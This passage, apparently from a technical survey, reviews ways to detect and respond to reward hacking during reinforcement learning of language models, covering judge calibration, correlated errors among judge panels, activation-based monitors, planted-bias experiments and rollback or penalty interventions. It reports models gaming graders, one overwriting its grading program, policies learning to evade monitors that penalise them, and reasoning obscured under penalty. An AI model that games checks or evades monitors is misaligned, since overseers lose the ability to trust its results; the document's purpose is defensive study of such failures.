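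On the hard problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers that the judge called correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the policy wasn't getting better at producing such answers, though a developer who saw only the positive gap might suspect exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that their calibration didn't carry over to a set where 83% of answers were wrong. Based on the arithmetic above, much of the change in sign would probably occur anyway once so few answers are right.

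Ranking within groups was also weaker than you would expect from the pooled figure of 0.956. When exactly one of the eight answers to a question was right, the calibrated judge scored it above all seven wrong answers 59.3% of the time.

The flat gap is good evidence against a large exploit in this run, but it can't exclude a small one. The reported errors imply a margin of about 0.03 for the gap at a single step and about 0.01 for an average over ten steps, even if we treat all the answers as independent. An exploit in 1% of outputs that earned 0.9 each time would move the gap by only 0.009. The study also used one random seed, one small policy and one subject, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

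### What to report about a training run

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a protocol for reporting this kind of evidence. They base each item on a published result, and many correspond to failures described in the earlier sections.

| What to report | A failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | A grader that accepts more wrong answers as the outputs change |
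| A trusted reward beside the training reward | A measured reward that rises while the true one falls |
| The best checkpoint as well as the last | A policy that improved and then got worse |
| Success within several attempts as well as on the first | Problems that the policy can no longer solve |
| Results for each category of question | A policy that refuses one subject because the judge rejected it |
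| Several random seeds | A collapse that happens in only half of runs |
| A random-reward baseline and a second model family | Gains that don't depend on the reward |

They also ask researchers to report the grader's exact version and settings, to separately describe the grader used for the final evaluation, and to test model judges with adversarial answers. They advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign that training is healthy.

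The protocol is meant to make published studies comparable. A developer who wants to intervene during training needs to measure more often than at the start and end, because a policy can find an exploit and adopt it almost completely in between. Between audits, the developer has to rely on signals that don't require trusted labels.

### Disagreement between reward models

One sign of drift is disagreement among several reward models that were trained on the same comparisons, but with different random seeds or base models, and that all score each new output. Their scores should be similar on familiar outputs, where the labels constrain them. On unfamiliar outputs, the models extrapolate differently, and a wide spread of scores suggests that at least some are wrong.

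The spread of an ensemble's scores doesn't reveal an error that all its models share. If an answer should score 1 and four models give it 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, they almost agree, although each overrates it by about 2. *Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles as the training reward and found that they reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members had some errors in common. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This makes sense because a reward model inherits many of its values from its base model.

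Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures shared error among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. A judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority of those people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for answers from one prompt also applies to judges:

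9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. More judges would add little, because with this correlation the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

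Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another method, which models what the judges have in common. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used its panel as a reward or monitor during training.

The figures may overstate how often the judges were clearly wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a judge that chose a reasonable minority reading counted as mistaken. But a test of preferences between pairs of answers gave almost the same result, 2.0 effective votes. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, and disagreement is more useful for choosing which outputs get trusted labels.

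### Changes in scores, length and format

A program needs no labels to track the average length of outputs, how many contain a list or a given phrase, and how widely the scores spread. These measurements take so little compute that they can cover every output. With 256 outputs per step, a rise in some feature from 2% of outputs over ten early steps to 6% over ten later ones would almost never happen by chance.

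These measures can give an early sign of trouble. In the collapse caused by a judge that accepted empty answers, the policy's outputs became extremely short. But a change in style can also come from learning. The average MATH-500 answer from Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The policy trained on the answer key reached a similar average of 1,049, so the growth doesn't by itself show that the first policy was exploiting a preference for length. In the hard-problem run, longer wrong answers tended to receive lower rewards.

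A comparison run with a trusted reward, like the one with the answer key, separates the two explanations well, but it requires such a reward to exist. Counting a feature requires knowing which one to count, and while length is an obvious candidate, a preference for one particular phrase is easy to miss.

### Outliers in the reward model's activations

Another approach looks at how the reward model represents an output internally. Before training, the developer records the model's activations on its training examples and calculates their mean, μ, and covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. For a new output with activations h, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

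d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, d², measures how unusual an output's activations are, allowing for correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An output with values of 2 and 2 has d² = 4.2. An output with values of 2 and −2 has d² = 80 because the two activations almost always rise together, even though neither value is extreme alone.

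A large distance means that the reward model is extrapolating, which is when its score is least reliable. Liu and colleagues note that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers shifts. The frozen image judge agreed less and less with an outside panel as its policy changed.

However, distance from the training data doesn't measure error, because an answer better than any in the data is also an outlier. The reward model can also overrate familiar outputs, as it did with the sentences copied by the summariser in the first section. Continual retraining weakens the signal further, because outputs containing an exploit are no longer unusual once the model has been refitted on data that includes it.

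### Monitors on the policy's activations

The policy's activations may also differ when it exploits a reward. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They converted the activations into sparse-autoencoder features, then trained a simple classifier on each of several layers to tell the two versions of each model apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all of an answer's tokens and these layers, and flags the answer if the average is 0.5 or more.

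The monitor was tested on new versions of the models whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers treated as correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal appeared early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that reads only part of an answer may work for one model and fail for another.

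This is promising, but the models learned to hack from written examples rather than from a faulty reward. The two training sets also differed in ways other than hacking, and the classifiers may have picked up some of those differences. A policy that discovers a new exploit during reinforcement learning might not produce the same activations.

Gupta and Joshi review a study closer to that case, in which Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could overwrite the program that graded its code. The researchers used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in the model's activations that represented taking a shortcut. The direction tracked hacking during training. Reducing the reward advantage of answers that scored high on this direction cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. The direction was specific to one known exploit.

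### Eight planted biases and an agent that looked for them

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting where the moment of exploitation is known. One model judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a planted feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. The researchers paired each feature with an instruction-following task and a health task, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on all eight combinations.

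They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when enough of the highest-scoring answers contained the feature and the extra reward was large enough. Because any threshold is partly arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The policy exploited six of the eight biases.

| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
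| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread, probably because training towards good answers also suppressed them. Conditional advantage played a similar role in the planted-keyword experiments, though in these six runs even the features tied to poor answers eventually spread. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly.

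The policy never exploited blessings in the instruction task or the format in the health task. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare there, and that the policy might have found them with longer training. Run length matters for the other biases too, since only two of the six exploits had begun by step 100, the point at which Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped their main runs.

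Once exploitation began, the feature usually became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. An audit every few hundred steps would therefore have missed the early stages of most of these exploits.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reliably reveal drift. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the policy's score on a separate instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Training without a planted bias had lowered the Arena-Hard score to 8.5, so the exploiting policy looked better on that benchmark. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may have rewarded the same habits.

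The last column of the table comes from an auditing agent, a language model with tools for analysing training logs. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but had no information about the planted biases or the separate clean score. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, counted how often the shortcut appeared, and estimated when it began to spread. It flagged all six exploited runs, and its estimates of when the spread began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread so gradually that the researchers' own thresholds put the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

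A general coding agent, Claude Code, also flagged every run, but it was less accurate about when the drift began. With one underlying model, it placed the start of self-praise in the health task at step 158 instead of 460. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed all three health runs, and showing them the scores did not help. A single answer containing a blessing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when such answers become more frequent. Gupta and Joshi report a similar benefit from comparison. Showing a detector ten records of coding agents at once raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, though the detector still scored no more than 0.4 on hacks that depended on the meaning of the work.

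The main comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. An agent asked to look for a shortcut could probably find some trend in any long log. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge has many overlapping ones. Because the agent needs late answers to compare with early ones, the test is better evidence that it can date an exploit in a log than of how soon it could warn someone during a run.

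### What to do after an alarm

When exploits are rare, a single flagged output is weak evidence of one. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an exploit, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 5.85% of all outputs, and only about 15% of the flagged outputs contain an exploit. A rise in the flag rate is more informative, and it is worth getting trusted labels for a sample of flagged outputs before deciding anything.

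If the audit confirms the problem, stopping the run prevents further damage but doesn't repair the policy. Rolling back to a checkpoint that predates the exploit can repair the policy, so it is useful to know accurately when the exploit began. It is safer to go back further than the estimated onset, since the exploit must have been spreading before it crossed any threshold.

Restarting with the same reward may repeat the failure. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B ten times on difficult programming problems with a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw in every run. With easier problems mixed in, it did so in 60% of runs. A policy that can earn reward by solving the problems gains less from exploiting the flaw, so changing the problems can be part of the response.

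Relabelling changes the reward itself. The developer adds trusted labels for the outputs that the reward model overrated, then retrains it. If the model ranks outputs correctly but its probabilities are wrong, a few labels may be enough. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests on a fixed set of programming answers, refitting the judge's two calibration parameters on 100 labelled examples cut its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. They suggest the same remedy for hard maths problems but haven't tested it. Refitting changes the scores but not their order, so a wrong answer ranked above a right one stays there. Correcting the order requires retraining the judge or giving it new information, such as the result of running the code.

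A developer can also subtract a penalty from the existing reward whenever a monitor flags an output. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy can exploit the monitor's errors. Wong and colleagues tested penalties based on activation monitors and on model judges, and most runs still ended in exploitation. They also simulated monitors by flipping correct verdicts at random. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real ones with equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern that a policy can learn.

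Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop the exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often, but once the monitor supplied a large part of the reward, training could mainly reinforce escaping detection. In some runs with the strongest penalties, the policy stopped solving the problems at all.

Dropping flagged outputs from training gives the policy less information about the monitor than penalising them does. With activation monitors, dropping outputs prevented the policy from learning to change its activations, although it could still find exploits the monitor had missed from the start. With model judges, dropping outputs worked no better than penalising them.

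A second monitor may not reveal that a policy has learned to evade the first. When policies learned to get past one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Shared errors therefore limit a panel's value before training and also weaken its check on a policy trained against one of its members. During training, trusted labels from a different kind of source, such as tests that run the code, are better evidence.

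The same concern applies to a policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes hiding the chain of thought from its automated graders. A grader that never reads the reasoning can't directly reward the policy for making it look acceptable, so the reasoning is more likely to remain useful to a monitor. Wong and colleagues cite one study in which penalising a policy for its reasoning led it to obscure that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders is probably only a partial protection, because they cite another study in which training on outputs alone could have the same effect.
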